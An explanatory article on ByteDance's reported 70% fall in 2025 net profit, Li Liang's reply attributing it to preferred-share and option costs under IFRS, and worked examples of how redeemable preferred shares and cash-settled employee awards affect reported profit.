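# ByteDance's 2025 profit drop and Li Liang's accounting explanation

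## What was reported about ByteDance's 2025 profit, and how did Li Liang answer?

ByteDance is a Chinese technology company that Zhang Yiming founded in Beijing in 2012. It owns the short-video app TikTok, TikTok's Chinese counterpart Douyin and the AI chatbot Doubao. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its online shopping business is growing fast. On 20 April 2026 Chinese media reported that its net profit for 2025 had fallen by more than 70%, and attributed the fall to spending on artificial intelligence. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, the part of ByteDance that runs Douyin, replied on the social network Weibo the same afternoon. He wrote that the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use, and that it reflected changes in preferred-share and option costs as well as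 new investment. Without those costs, he wrote, revenue and profit had both grown.

The press reports and Li's explanation can both be true, because they partly refer to different measures of profit. ByteDance has not published the figures needed to work out how much each cause contributed.

### How a private company's results get out

ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange and publishes no accounts, whereas a listed company must publish audited accounts with notes explaining what went into each line. ByteDance reports to its investors and tells its staff a good deal, and its figures reach the press through them. In June 2021, as The Information put it, the company revealed its 2020 results to employees "and by extension, to the press". Reuters reported a net loss of $45 billion, due in part to preferred shares, based on a memo of that staff meeting. ByteDance declined to comment. Coco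 Feng of the *South China Morning Post* cited two people in reporting that the chief financial officer, Julie Gao, told an internal meeting in 2022 that there were no plans to go public. The sources for Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) asked for anonymity because they were discussing private financials.

A source who has seen an update for shareholders may correctly report that net profit fell 70% but leave out what readers most need to know, which is what items the company included in that figure. Outsiders can't look this up because they don't have the notes to the financial statements.

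### The report of 20 April 2026

The story began as an exclusive on 36Kr, a Chinese technology and business news site. Index.vn, which relays the *South China Morning Post*'s coverage, attributes the figures to 36Kr and the newspaper *Securities Times*, which both cited people familiar with the matter.

Those people said net profit had fallen by more than 70%. Revenue had grown by about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad, which raised the overseas share from 25% to more than 30%. They also said sales through TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, had risen nearly 70% by value. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026), crediting *Securities Times*, adds that ByteDance had sharply raised its AI spending in the third and fourth quarters, which reduced its net profit margin (net profit as a share of revenue).

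The revenue percentages are reasonably consistent. If overseas revenue started at a quarter of the total and grew by 50% while the rest grew by 20%, total revenue grew by about 27% and the overseas share rose to just under 30%. With net profit down 70%, that growth implies that the net margin fell to less than a quarter of its 2024 level. The explanation offered that morning for such a large drop in a fast-growing business was AI.

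Other outlets followed within hours. At 13:52, *China Daily* published an English version based on domestic media reports, *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending* (Li Jiaying, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) published a news flash at 14:17, citing its own sources. Its longer article, *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026), quoted a single source who said the money had gone on computing power, infrastructure and research. Jiemian's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* (Yang) also cited one person familiar with the matter, and listed AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure as areas of spending.

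These reports give the same rounded figures, so they may well come from one person or document, and having several of them adds little corroboration. An investor briefing is one plausible source. Yang also reports that ByteDance had told shareholders to expect more technology spending in 2026, along with extra compliance costs overseas.

ByteDance itself did not respond to Yang's request for comment. TechNode's summary of the Jiemian story also noted that the company had not commented, and Lv wrote that it had not officially confirmed the figures. But Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026), published at 7:22 that evening, states that ByteDance "disclosed the operational data for 2025 on Monday". Caixin probably used "disclosed" loosely, since the same paragraph credits the overseas share of revenue to "sources with knowledge of the matter", which would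 be odd if the company had just released that number. Read literally, "disclosed" would mean that the figures were a company statement and not a leak, and nothing in the other coverage supports that.

None of the sources gave the profit in yuan or dollars, but two outlets estimated it from a reported 2024 net profit of $33 billion. Lv arrived at about $9 billion for 2025, and the *South China Morning Post*, as relayed by Index.vn, at about $10 billion. A 70% fall from $33 billion would leave $9.9 billion, but neither outlet establishes that the $33 billion uses the same accounting basis as the 70% fall. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the $33 billion also fits a report that profit rose. Dong Jing (董静), in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, later relayed a figure from The Information of $42 billion for 2025, up 27%, which implies about $33 billion for 2024.

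### The lines of an income statement

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as wages, marketing, research and the yearly charge for servers. Net profit also accounts for everything else, including tax and changes in the value of financial items. A margin is either kind of profit as a percentage of revenue.

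The two items in Li's reply usually enter the profit calculation at different stages. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Four days before the reply, while denying a rumour about one AI researcher's salary, Li said that everyone who joins ByteDance's Seed research team receives cash plus options in ByteDance and Doubao that vest (become the employee's to use) over four years, according to Yicai (2026). The company books the value of such options as a staff cost, so they reduce operating profit.

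Preferred shares give investors rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first. IFRS can require a company to treat them as a liability at their current value, so a rise in their value counts as a loss. Companies commonly list that loss below operating profit on the income statement.

A hypothetical company illustrates the difference. Its net profit falls 75%, from 20 in its first year to 5 in its second. The last two columns show two ways this could happen.

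| | Year 1 | Year 2, if option and preferred-share costs jump | Year 2, if spending jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Running costs, without options | 70 | 94 | 119 |
| Option costs | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Operating profit** | **25** | **26** | **6** |
| Loss on preferred shares | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Tax | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Net profit** | **20** | **5** | **5** |
| Net profit with option costs and preferred-share loss added back | 25 | 31 | 10 |

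(The middle case assumes that the loss on preferred shares brings no tax relief.)

Net profit falls 75% in both the middle and right-hand columns, so that figure alone is not enough to tell them apart. In the middle column the business does a little better than before, while in the right-hand column its operating profit drops by three quarters. The press reports of 20 April described something like the right-hand column, and Li's reply describes something like the middle one.

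### Li's claims

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, has the fullest English version of the post. Li starts by saying that the 70% figure is based on IFRS. The Information reported that ByteDance described its accounts in 2021 as audited under IFRS, which is consistent with this. Li does not say the figure is wrong. He comes close to confirming it by explaining what it includes, which the company did not do for any of the reporters who asked.

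Li then says the figure reflects rising investment in emerging businesses and fluctuations in preferred-stock and option-related costs. "Emerging businesses" presumably includes AI but is a broader term, so Li does not adopt the reports' explanation as they worded it.

The dispute depends on Li's next claim, that overall revenue and profit kept growing if changes in preferred-stock and option-related costs are excluded. Revenue growth was never in doubt, since neither item affects revenue and the press had already reported strong sales. The claim about profit is new but imprecise. Li does not specify whether he means operating profit or net profit with the two items added back, and he gives no growth rate. His claim would be true of either measure in the middle column above, where operating profit grows by 4% and the added-back figure by 24%.

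In his last point, Li conceded that operating margin fell in the second half of 2025, because growth in Douyin's e-commerce business slowed and investment in new businesses rose, but he said it fell less steeply than the media had reported. Yang and Lv did not mention the Douyin slowdown in their accounts, and described e-commerce only as the driver of growth abroad. Li's comparison with the media reports is harder to assess, because CnTechPost, TechNode and The Standard describe a shrinking *net* profit margin, while Li refers to the *operating* margin. A mild fall in operating margin does not contradict a steep fall in net margin. In the middle column, for example, the operating margin falls from 25% to 20% while the net margin falls from 20% to about 4%.

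Li did not give the net profit, the size of the preferred-share and option costs, the growth rate without those costs, or the change in margin.

### How the versions of his post differ

English-language outlets reported Li's brief statement with different meanings. In The Standard, he names the accounting items alongside investment without ranking them. In Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), he says the drop "stemmed mainly from" preferred-stock and option costs, which did not reflect actual operations. Index.vn omits preferred shares and attributes the gap to employee options alone. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* includes both items, but in its version Li acknowledges a "slight" drop in *profit* in the second half, while The Standard and Caixin refer to operating margin.

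The word "mainly" looks like the biggest discrepancy, and Caixin may have added it. A little arithmetic makes it matter less. Suppose that Li's "profit" means net profit with the two items added back, and ignore tax. If that total rose while net profit itself fell, then the items must have grown by more than net profit fell:

growth in excluded costs > fall in net profit > 70% of 2024 net profit

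The 2024 net profit here is the IFRS figure. In the invented company, the excluded costs grow by 21, from 5 to 26, and net profit falls by 15. If ByteDance's profit grew once the two accounting items were excluded, as Li claims, then those items must have grown by more than net profit fell, whether or not he wrote "mainly". Investment may still have kept profit lower than it would otherwise have been, but by his account it cannot have caused the 70% fall. His claim would be false if the two items had grown by, for example, only half as much as net profit fell.

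Index.vn leaves out the preferred shares, which changes the claim more seriously. Option costs are a form of pay and so a cost of running the business, whereas a loss on preferred shares is a change in the estimated value of what investors hold. If option costs alone explained the gap, they would have had to rise by more than 70% of a year's net profit. The Standard, Caixin and City News Service all mention preferred shares, so Index.vn almost certainly dropped them in summarising. City News Service reports a "slight" drop in profit, but a fall in the margin is better supported. Profit can grow while the margin shrinks if revenue grows faster, which is what Li describes for the year.

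Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026), published at 6:27 p.m. on 20 April in New York (the morning of 21 April in Beijing), gave AI spending as the only cause, so some readers never saw Li's explanation.

### How far Li speaks for ByteDance

Li posts under the account name "Douyin Group Li Liang". In one post, reproduced by Webull, he explains new platform rules on financial content. That post and his denial about the researcher's salary make him look like a regular public voice for the company, but his posts are not quite company statements. On 5 November 2026, Sina's *抖音副总裁李亮：因近期言辞激烈已被公司批评* (2026) carried another post, written after a public quarrel with Qin Shuo, in which he said the company had criticised him for the heated language of his recent remarks. He was still a vice-president at the time. Since the company reprimanded him for his posts, it probably does not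 approve each one beforehand.

Li's reply of 20 April is best treated as a claim by a well-placed insider with an interest in making the company look healthy. He gave his name, unlike the sources for the 70% figure, but neither he nor they provided financial accounts that an outsider could check.

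## Why can a company's rising value show up as a loss under IFRS?

Li Liang's reply mentions preferred-share costs, though shares don't normally cost a company anything. If a company's ordinary shares double in value, its profit stays the same. But preferred shares often give holders a right to get their money back, which can make the shares a liability (something the company owes) rather than equity (the owners' stake in whatever is left after debts).

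When a company records its preferred shares as a liability, a rise in their value counts as a loss, and the company books no matching gain. Most of the increase in a company's value comes from things like expected growth, which it does not record as an asset. The income statement therefore shows the preferred investors' part of the increase as a loss and leaves out the other shareholders' part, which may be much larger.

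### When a share counts as a debt

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes IFRS. Its *International Accounting Standard 32 Financial Instruments* (IAS 32) sets out how companies distinguish debt from equity. All or part of an instrument is a liability if anyone can force the company to pay cash, or if the company will settle in its own shares and might have to hand over a variable number of them. This applies even if the instrument is legally called a share.

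A redemption right, which lets an investor make the company buy back its shares, meets the cash part of the test. In a nearly identical example, the IASB classifies a preference share (another name for a preferred share) as a liability if the holder can demand a fixed or determinable amount for it on or after a particular date. This applies even if the holder doesn't intend to redeem the share, because the company has no unconditional right to refuse. Neither a shortage of cash nor the need for a regulator's approval cancels the obligation. If only the company can choose to redeem, however, it has no obligation, and the shares can be equity.

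Technology companies often sell redeemable preferred shares before they list. In Sito's *How preferred shares affect the bottom line at tech companies*, Paul Lau, head of capital markets at KPMG China, says holders can choose to redeem these shares at some future date if there is no initial public offering. Even a company that is confident it will list can't guarantee it, because a listing needs willing buyers and a regulator's consent. Under IAS 32, an obligation to pay that depends on an uncertain event outside both sides' control is still a liability, unless the clause is not genuine or applies only in liquidation. The IASB treats a clause as not genuine only if it concerns an event that is "extremely rare, highly abnormal and very unlikely to occur". IAS 32 also makes an exception for some redeemable shares that rank behind all other claims, but this excludes preferred shares whose holders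 are paid before ordinary shareholders in a liquidation.

The rule about variable numbers of shares covers companies that use their own shares as currency. If a company promises to deliver $100 worth of its shares, it has a debt of $100. If the share price halves, it must deliver twice as many shares, so the recipient does not bear an owner's risk.

Adjustable conversion terms can have a similar effect. Suppose an investor can swap each preferred share for one ordinary share, but gets two if the company later sells new shares at half the price. The number of shares depends on later events. In 2014 the IASB's interpretations committee considered an instrument that would convert into a variable number of shares between a fixed minimum and maximum. It concluded that the entire obligation was a liability, because the definition of a liability sets no minimum for how much the number must vary.

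Redemption rights and adjustable conversion terms affect profit differently, which matters for ByteDance. If investors can redeem for a fixed sum or convert into a fixed number of shares, IAS 32 splits the instrument into debt (the promise to repay) and equity (the right to convert). Companies do not remeasure equity, so a rise in the value of the conversion right never reaches profit, and the company books only interest on the debt. The audit firm PwC gives redeemable preferred stock with discretionary dividends as another example of an instrument that IFRS splits into debt and equity.

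If the number of shares is adjustable, the conversion right can't be equity, and the company has to keep restating the right's value. A redemption right is enough to create a liability, but the company's rising value usually affects its profit only if the conversion right is adjustable. A redemption price that follows the company's value would have the same effect. Currency can matter too. In 2005, the interpretations committee decided that an option to swap a fixed number of shares for a fixed amount of foreign currency was a liability.

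### How the company measures the debt

Once a company classifies a preferred share as a liability, it measures that liability under the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 9 Financial Instruments* (2014) (IFRS 9). The default method is amortised cost, in which the company starts with the value of the debt on the first day and adds interest at a constant rate until it reaches the repayment amount. This method works poorly for a share with an adjustable conversion right, because the value of that right depends mostly on the share price. IFRS 9 offers two ways to account for such a share.

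The company either measures the whole instrument at fair value and books the changes in profit, or splits it into a "host" debt and a derivative (a contract whose value follows something else, here mainly the share price). If it splits the instrument, it measures the host at amortised cost and the derivative at fair value through profit. The IASB requires this split when the derivative isn't closely related to the host and would count as a derivative on its own, unless the company already measures the whole instrument at fair value. If the company can't value the derivative separately, it has to measure the whole instrument at fair value.

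A company chooses how to measure its preferred shares when it first records them, and can't change the method later. So ByteDance could not have moved its existing preferred shares from fair value to amortised cost in 2025 to avoid a large loss.

Changes in the company's own credit risk, meaning the risk that it will fail to pay, are an exception. A debt loses value when the borrower becomes less likely to repay it, so without an exception a company could report a gain because its finances had worsened. *Accounting for financial liabilities is not substantially impacted*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that the standard before IFRS 9 put all such changes in profit. For liabilities that a company has chosen to measure at fair value, IFRS 9 moved the credit-risk part to other comprehensive income, a separate statement of gains and losses outside net profit. (The company keeps it in profit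 if moving it would create a mismatch with related assets.) The exception probably makes little difference for a thriving company, because most of the rise in its preferred shares comes from the conversion right rather than a lower risk of default.

Under IAS 32, a company records gains and losses on a liability in profit or loss even when the holder has a right to a share of what is left after all other claims. An investor's gain can therefore be the company's loss, even if the investor shares in the company's success as an owner would. The company must show these gains and losses separately if readers need that for a useful summary.

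### A three-year example

Suppose investors pay $1 billion for preferred shares that convert into 10% of a company, which values the company at $10 billion. They can ask for their $1 billion back if the company never lists, and their conversion terms are adjustable. The company measures the whole instrument at fair value through profit or loss. In this simplified example, that fair value is 10% of the company's value, and the company's credit risk does not change.

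The value of the company doubles in the first year and falls by a quarter in the second. In the third year it lists at an unchanged value, without selling new shares, and the preferred shares convert. The company makes these entries (in billions of dollars):

| Event | Change in the preferred-share liability | Other side of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Investors pay for the shares | +1.0 | Cash rises by 1.0 |
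| Year 1: value doubles from 10 to 20 | +1.0 | Loss of 1.0 |
| Year 2: value falls from 20 to 15 | −0.5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Year 3: company lists at 15 and the shares convert | −1.5 | Equity rises by 1.5 |

Now suppose that the business earns an operating profit of $0.4 billion in cash every year, pays no tax and starts with nothing else on its balance sheet. Its accounts would look like this:

| | At the start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
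|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain or loss on preferred shares | – | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| **Net profit** | – | **−0.6** | **0.9** | **0.4** |
| Cash at year end | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Preferred-share liability at year end | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Equity at year end | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

No cash leaves the company, so its cash grows by exactly its operating profit each year, even in the year it reports a $0.6 billion loss. At the end of that year it has negative equity, which would normally suggest that its debts exceed its assets, but it has $1.4 billion in the bank and no one has asked to be paid any of it.

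The company also reports its highest net profit in year 2, when its owners lose a quarter of their wealth. In year 3 its net profit falls by 56%, although the business performs as before and there is no loss on the preferred shares. The fall comes entirely from the gain on those shares in year 2. So when a company like ByteDance reports a large drop in net profit, the cause could be a loss in the later year, a gain in the earlier one, or both.

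The listing ends the remeasurement because the investors swap their preferred shares for ordinary ones. They no longer have a right to their money back, so the company no longer has a liability. The company remeasures the shares one last time and moves the balance into equity. If it had listed at $18 billion, it would have booked a final loss of $0.3 billion before moving $1.8 billion into equity. The conversion itself produces no gain or loss because the liability already equals the value of the shares the investors receive. The IASB states the same rule for convertible instruments that reach maturity.

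Stock exchanges may also want investors' special rights to end. The Hong Kong exchange operator HKEX has asked companies to remove conversion-price resets from convertible instruments and to end the holders' special rights, so that all shareholders are treated equally. It described these requests in guidance updated in 2017, which it has since merged into a broader guide.

The effect on a balance sheet can be very large. Kuaishou, a rival of Douyin, listed in Hong Kong in 2021. Its *Annual Report 2021* shows that equity rose that year from minus RMB160.0 billion to RMB45.1 billion, despite a loss of RMB78.1 billion, and non-current liabilities fell from RMB189.0 billion to RMB10.2 billion. New money from the listing accounts for some of the increase in equity.

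Chinese media have explained ByteDance's accounts with a similar example. In Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed*, which relays an analysis by the Chinese outlet LatePost, investors buy in when ByteDance is worth $10 billion, its value rises to $50 billion, and it records a "loss" of $40 billion that listing will later offset. This gets the direction right but simplifies in two ways. The loss would only be $40 billion if the preferred investors held the whole company. As a rough rule:

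loss on preferred shares ≈ preferred investors' share of the company × rise in the company's value

With a 10% stake, the loss would be $4 billion. The word "offset" is also misleading if readers take it to mean a later profit. In the three-year example, the company books net losses of $0.5 billion on its preferred shares and never reverses them. When the company lists, its equity recovers because the liability disappears.

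The result depends much more on the contract than on the IFRS 9 route. Suppose investors can redeem after five years for $1 billion and the company would pay 6% on ordinary debt. The promise to repay is worth $747 million at the start, and the conversion right makes up the other $253 million. If the company splits the instrument into a host and a derivative, it books $45 million of interest and a $955 million loss on the derivative in year 1, for the same total of $1 billion. But if the conversion terms are fixed, so that the right to convert is equity, it books only the $45 million.

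### Estimating a price without a market

The $2 billion and $1.5 billion in the example are estimates, because a private company has no quoted share price. Fair value means the price in an orderly sale on the reporting date, so the company or its valuer must estimate what buyers would have paid. Valuers commonly combine several methods.

A recent deal is usually the best evidence of what shares are worth. If investors bought new preferred shares in November, their price is a good starting point for a December valuation. The valuer still has to adjust for anything that has happened since, and for differences between the shares. For example, the newest investors often have the right to get their money back before earlier ones, which makes their shares worth more.

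Without a recent deal, a valuer can forecast the cash that the business will generate and discount it, meaning reduce each year's amount to reflect the wait and the risk. In the simplest version, cash grows at the same rate forever:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company that will generate $1 billion next year, with growth of 5%, is worth $20 billion at a discount rate of 10% and $16.7 billion at 11%. Two competent valuers could easily differ by that one percentage point, which would change the value of a 10% stake by about $0.33 billion. That is most of a year's operating profit in the example above.

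The valuer then has to divide the total between the classes of shares. Simply giving the preferred investors 10% misses their right to take $1 billion instead. If someone bought the whole company, the preferred investors would:

- take everything if the price was below $1 billion;
- take $1 billion if it was between $1 billion and $10 billion;
- convert and take 10% if it was above $10 billion.

Valuers can price this with the same mathematics that traders use for options. Let V be the company's total value today in billions, and let C(K) be the value today of an option to buy the whole company for K billion at the time of the sale. Then:

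value of preferred shares = V − C(1) + 0.1 × C(10)

The first two terms cover the preferred investors' claim to everything up to $1 billion, and the last covers their 10% of anything above $10 billion. The standard Black–Scholes formula for C(K) uses the time until the sale, an interest rate and the volatility of the company's value (how much it tends to move). With three years until the sale, a zero interest rate and volatility of 50% a year, the preferred shares are worth about $2.14 billion when the company is worth $20 billion, compared with $2 billion under the simple 10% calculation. When the company is worth $15 billion, they are worth about $1.71 billion, compared with $1.5 billion.

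The company's value fell by 25% between those two dates, but the preferred shares lost only 20%, because the right to get $1 billion back becomes more valuable as the company's value falls. The gain in year 2 would be $0.43 billion instead of $0.5 billion. The method also implies that headline valuations are too high. If investors pay $1 billion for a protected 10% stake, the other 90% is worth less than $9 billion, because the ordinary shares lack that protection.

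The protection matters less as a listing approaches, because it disappears on conversion. Valuers therefore often estimate separate values for a listing, a sale and a redemption, and weight each by its likelihood. The resulting figure depends a good deal on judgement, and it feeds directly into net profit.

### The same shares under US GAAP

US GAAP, the accounting rules US companies use, would keep most of these swings out of profit because it defines liabilities more narrowly. Under IFRS, shares that oblige the company to transfer assets are generally liabilities even if the obligation is conditional, according to the audit firm Deloitte's technical guidance, *2.4 Distinguishing Liabilities From Equity*. Under US GAAP, they are liabilities only if the obligation is unconditional, according to Deloitte's *11.1 Background*. A redemption right that investors can choose not to use does not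 create an unconditional obligation.

Deloitte's *9.4 Classification* describes preferred stock that the holder can make the company repurchase for $33 million. Under US GAAP, the stock isn't a liability, because the holder might never ask. But the company can't refuse if the holder does ask, so it can't treat the stock as ordinary equity either. It puts the stock in "temporary equity", also called mezzanine equity, a category between debt and equity. The audit firm KPMG points out that IFRS has no such category. PwC notes that identical redeemable instruments can be liabilities under IFRS and equity under US GAAP.

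Companies do sometimes remeasure temporary equity. Deloitte's *9.5 Measurement* sets out the rules:

| Can the investors redeem? | What the company does under US GAAP |
|---|---|
| Yes, now | Adjusts the shares to the maximum redemption amount |
| Not yet, but they probably will be able to | Adjusts them to the current redemption amount, or moves towards the redemption amount over time |
| Not now, and probably never | Has no need to remeasure them |

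The adjusted amount can't fall below the initial amount. The company takes any increase from retained earnings (profits kept from earlier years), as if it had paid a dividend, so the increase does not reduce net profit. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, do not allow companies to measure these shares at fair value through earnings instead.

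In one of Deloitte's US GAAP examples, a company issues preferred stock for $100 that investors will be able to redeem at the market price of its common stock. That price rises to $150. The company has chosen to carry the preferred stock at its current redemption amount, so it raises the carrying amount by $50 and takes the $50 from retained earnings. Under IFRS, the same increase would normally be a $50 loss. The company in the three-year example would report a net profit of $0.4 billion every year under US GAAP, instead of a $0.6 billion loss followed by profits of $0.9 billion and $0.4 billion.

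A US company does sometimes have to separate a derivative from its preferred stock and record changes in the derivative's value in profit. The SEC requires the companies it regulates to use the temporary-equity category, but PwC describes it as encouraged, not required, for private companies. Still, comparing ByteDance's net profit with an American rival's can be misleading if only one figure includes preferred-share losses.

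The gap is unlikely to close soon. The IASB has been reviewing IAS 32 for several years in a project called *Financial Instruments with Characteristics of Equity*, and has proposed clarifying how companies account for obligations to buy their own shares. On 22 September 2026, all 12 board members tentatively agreed that gains and losses from remeasuring those obligations should be included in profit or loss. The IASB plans to issue the final amendments in the first half of 2027.

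### ByteDance's preferred shares

Several reports indicate that ByteDance's accounts have worked this way. Reuters attributed part of the company's 2020 loss to preferred shares, and Pandaily reported that most of its 2021 loss came from changes in the fair value of "convertible bonds". That phrase is probably a loose translation of convertible preferred shares, because LatePost's example is about investors who buy stakes in the company and Li also refers to preferred stock. But ByteDance might have had convertible bonds as well.

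Some terms of ByteDance's preferred shares can be inferred from its accounting. Under IFRS, changes in the fair value of a company's own equity do not affect its profit. If changes in the value of the preferred shares affected ByteDance's net profit, it must have classed at least some of them as liabilities, which suggests that investors have a redemption right, an adjustable conversion right or both. A right to get a fixed sum back, combined with fixed conversion terms, would have produced interest rather than large losses when the company's value rose. So the conversion terms probably fail the fixed-number test, or the redemption price follows ByteDance's value. Currency is another possible reason, if investors paid in dollars for shares in a company that keeps its main accounts in yuan. Li's mention of "fluctuations" in preferred-stock costs suggests that the shares were still liabilities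 in 2025.

Neither Li's post nor Pandaily's article gives the redemption price, the date from which investors can redeem, or how the conversion terms adjust. They also leave out which IFRS 9 route ByteDance uses and how it values the shares. The biggest omission for checking Li's account is the preferred investors' stake in the company. If they hold 20%, a $100 billion rise in ByteDance's value would reduce its net profit by about $20 billion, and if they hold 50%, by about $50 billion.

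The charge for 2025 depends on the fair value at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025. How much the charge changed from the previous year also depends on the fair value at the end of 2023. A price from a private share sale in the middle of the year is only a rough guide to any of these values.

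## Why do employee options cost more when the share price rises?

When a company's share price rises, new employee awards cost more because each one is worth more on the day the company grants it. Awards that employees already hold can also cost more, but only if the company owes cash for them. If it owes shares instead, it fixes the value of each award at the start. ByteDance regularly buys shares back from its employees, so outsiders can't easily tell which treatment it uses.

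The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 2 Share-based Payment* (2004) (IFRS 2) sets the accounting rules for share-based payment, which is pay in shares, options or cash tied to the share price. Companies normally record it as an expense, like salaries. An award is "equity-settled" if the company pays it in its own shares or options, and "cash-settled" if it pays cash that depends on the share price.

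For an equity-settled award, the company estimates the fair value on the grant date and spreads it over the vesting period, the time an employee must work to earn the award. The company never updates that value, but it does update the number of awards it expects to vest, so it ends up recording no cost for an employee who leaves before earning any.

For a cash-settled award, the company builds up a liability as the employee works. It restates the liability at fair value on every reporting date until it pays, and records any change in profit or loss. The total charge over the award's life equals the cash the employee receives.

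### One award, two sets of charges

Suppose a company grants 1,000 awards, each worth one share, when its share price is $100. They all vest after four years, and no employees leave. The price is $120 after one year and $150 after two, and then stays there.

| | Price at year end | Equity-settled: charge | Cash-settled: liability at year end | Cash-settled: charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $120 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
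| Year 2 | $150 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| Year 3 | $150 | $25,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| Year 4 | $150 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| **Total** | | **$100,000** | | **$150,000** |

The liability follows a simple formula:

liability = number of awards × current price × fraction of the vesting period worked

At the end of year 2, the liability is 1,000 × $150 × 2/4, or $75,000. It was $30,000 a year earlier, so the charge is $45,000. Of this, $37,500 is for work done in year 2. The other $7,500 is a catch-up for year 1, because the quarter of the awards that employees earned then is now worth $30 more per share. The charge therefore rises by 50%, while the share price rises by 25% and the company grants no new awards.

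The cash-settled charge can also fall sharply. If the price had dropped back to $100 in year 3, the liability would have stayed at $75,000 and that year's charge would have been zero.

The company keeps remeasuring the awards after they vest. If employees kept their awards for a fifth year and the price rose by another $30, the company would book $30,000 more in expense for work they had already finished, while an equity-settled award would add no expense that year.

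Options with a substantial exercise price (what the employee pays for each share) are even more sensitive to the share price. An option to buy at $60 is worth at least $40 when the share price is $100, and at least $90 when it is $150. In this example, a 50% rise in the share price more than doubles the option's minimum value.

The timing of the charge also depends on how awards vest. Many vest in instalments, and under IFRS a company treats each instalment as a separate award with its own vesting period. If 250 of the 1,000 awards vested each year, the equity-settled charges would be about $52,000, $27,000, $15,000 and $6,000 instead of four equal amounts. The first-year charge includes the whole cost of the first instalment, half the cost of the second, and so on. A company that starts granting more awards can therefore record over half of the extra cost within 12 months.

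### When a buyback affects profit

A company that buys back shares its employees already own usually records no expense. Under IFRS 2, it deducts the payment from equity and records only the part above fair value as an expense. If it pays $150 each for 1,000 shares worth $150 each, its equity falls by $150,000 and its profit doesn't change. If it pays $160 each, it records an expense of $10,000.

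However, regular buybacks can change how a company accounts for the original award. Under IFRS 2, a company that can choose between paying in cash and paying in shares has an obligation to pay cash if it has "a past practice or a stated policy of settling in cash", or if it generally pays cash whenever employees ask. The award is then cash-settled, even though the contract lets the company issue shares. An award of shares that employees can make the company redeem is also cash-settled.

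The accounting is less clear when a company issues shares and buys them back later. One could argue that it paid in shares and then made a separate purchase. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, discusses a company that has no obligation to buy back employees' shares but has so far accepted every offer to sell, at the market price, an opportunity other shareholders don't get. Grant Thornton thinks different approaches may be acceptable, and that some companies would treat the awards as cash-settled because they have created a valid expectation of cash. Two companies with identical buybacks could therefore report different profits. In the example above, their charges would differ by $20,000 in year 2.

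### ByteDance's buybacks

ByteDance has offered to buy employees' shares since at least October 2021, when it paid $132 each. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance starts new round of employee stock buy-backs* (2022) reports that price and says top performers could exchange their annual bonuses for shares at $142. Coverage of the early rounds suggests they happened about once a year. By 2024, ByteDance was making offers every spring and autumn.

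ByteDance has usually paid former employees less than current ones for their shares. Kaya Yurieff reported in The Information (*ByteDance Increases Share Price in Latest Employee Buyback*) that the company offered current staff $171 and former staff $145 in March 2024, then about $181 and $154 in the following round, a discount of about 15% both times. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported an autumn 2025 price of $200.41 for current employees, up from $189.90 about six months earlier. CoinCentral's *ByteDance Offers Higher Payouts to Ex-Employees as Valuation Climbs* puts the price for former employees at $180.40, up 12%, which would cut their discount to 10%. CoinCentral is a cryptocurrency site and not an obvious authority on ByteDance, but its numbers fit the earlier pattern, because a 12% rise implies a previous price of about $161, or 85% of $189.90.

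*字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives details of a letter that ByteDance sent to all staff on 13 October 2026, offering $241.35 a share before tax. Employees who had recently left because of business changes would get the same price as current staff. The letter also set limits on how much of each vested batch employees can ask to sell:

| Type of option | Limit on sales |
|---|---|
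| Part of the regular pay package | 50% on vesting, plus 10 percentage points for each full year afterwards |
| Performance award granted before 2026 | 100% on vesting |
| Performance award granted from 2026 | 55% on vesting, plus 15 percentage points for each full year afterwards |
| Bonus award | 50% one year after the first vesting date, 100% after two years |

ByteDance has not disclosed whether it classifies these awards as equity-settled or cash-settled. The case for cash-settled is fairly strong, because the company has bought back shares for five years and publishes a schedule to staff under which they can eventually ask to sell everything. But employees can only *apply* to sell, and ByteDance describes the programme as voluntary. When it offered $160 a share in 2023, a spokesperson said the aim was to provide liquidity (a way to turn shares into cash), according to Zee Business'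 *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back shares from staff*.

Unlike the company in Grant Thornton's example, ByteDance also buys shares from outside investors. In November 2026 it was planning to buy up to $6 billion of their shares, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购* relayed that the price was $241.35, the same as for staff. This makes the staff programme look a little more like an ordinary share repurchase.

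The matching price also suggests that ByteDance doesn't pay employees a premium, which would be an expense. In 2025 it may even have paid them less than fair value. The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation* (2025) reports that at least three major investors had raised their valuations of the company to more than $400 billion.

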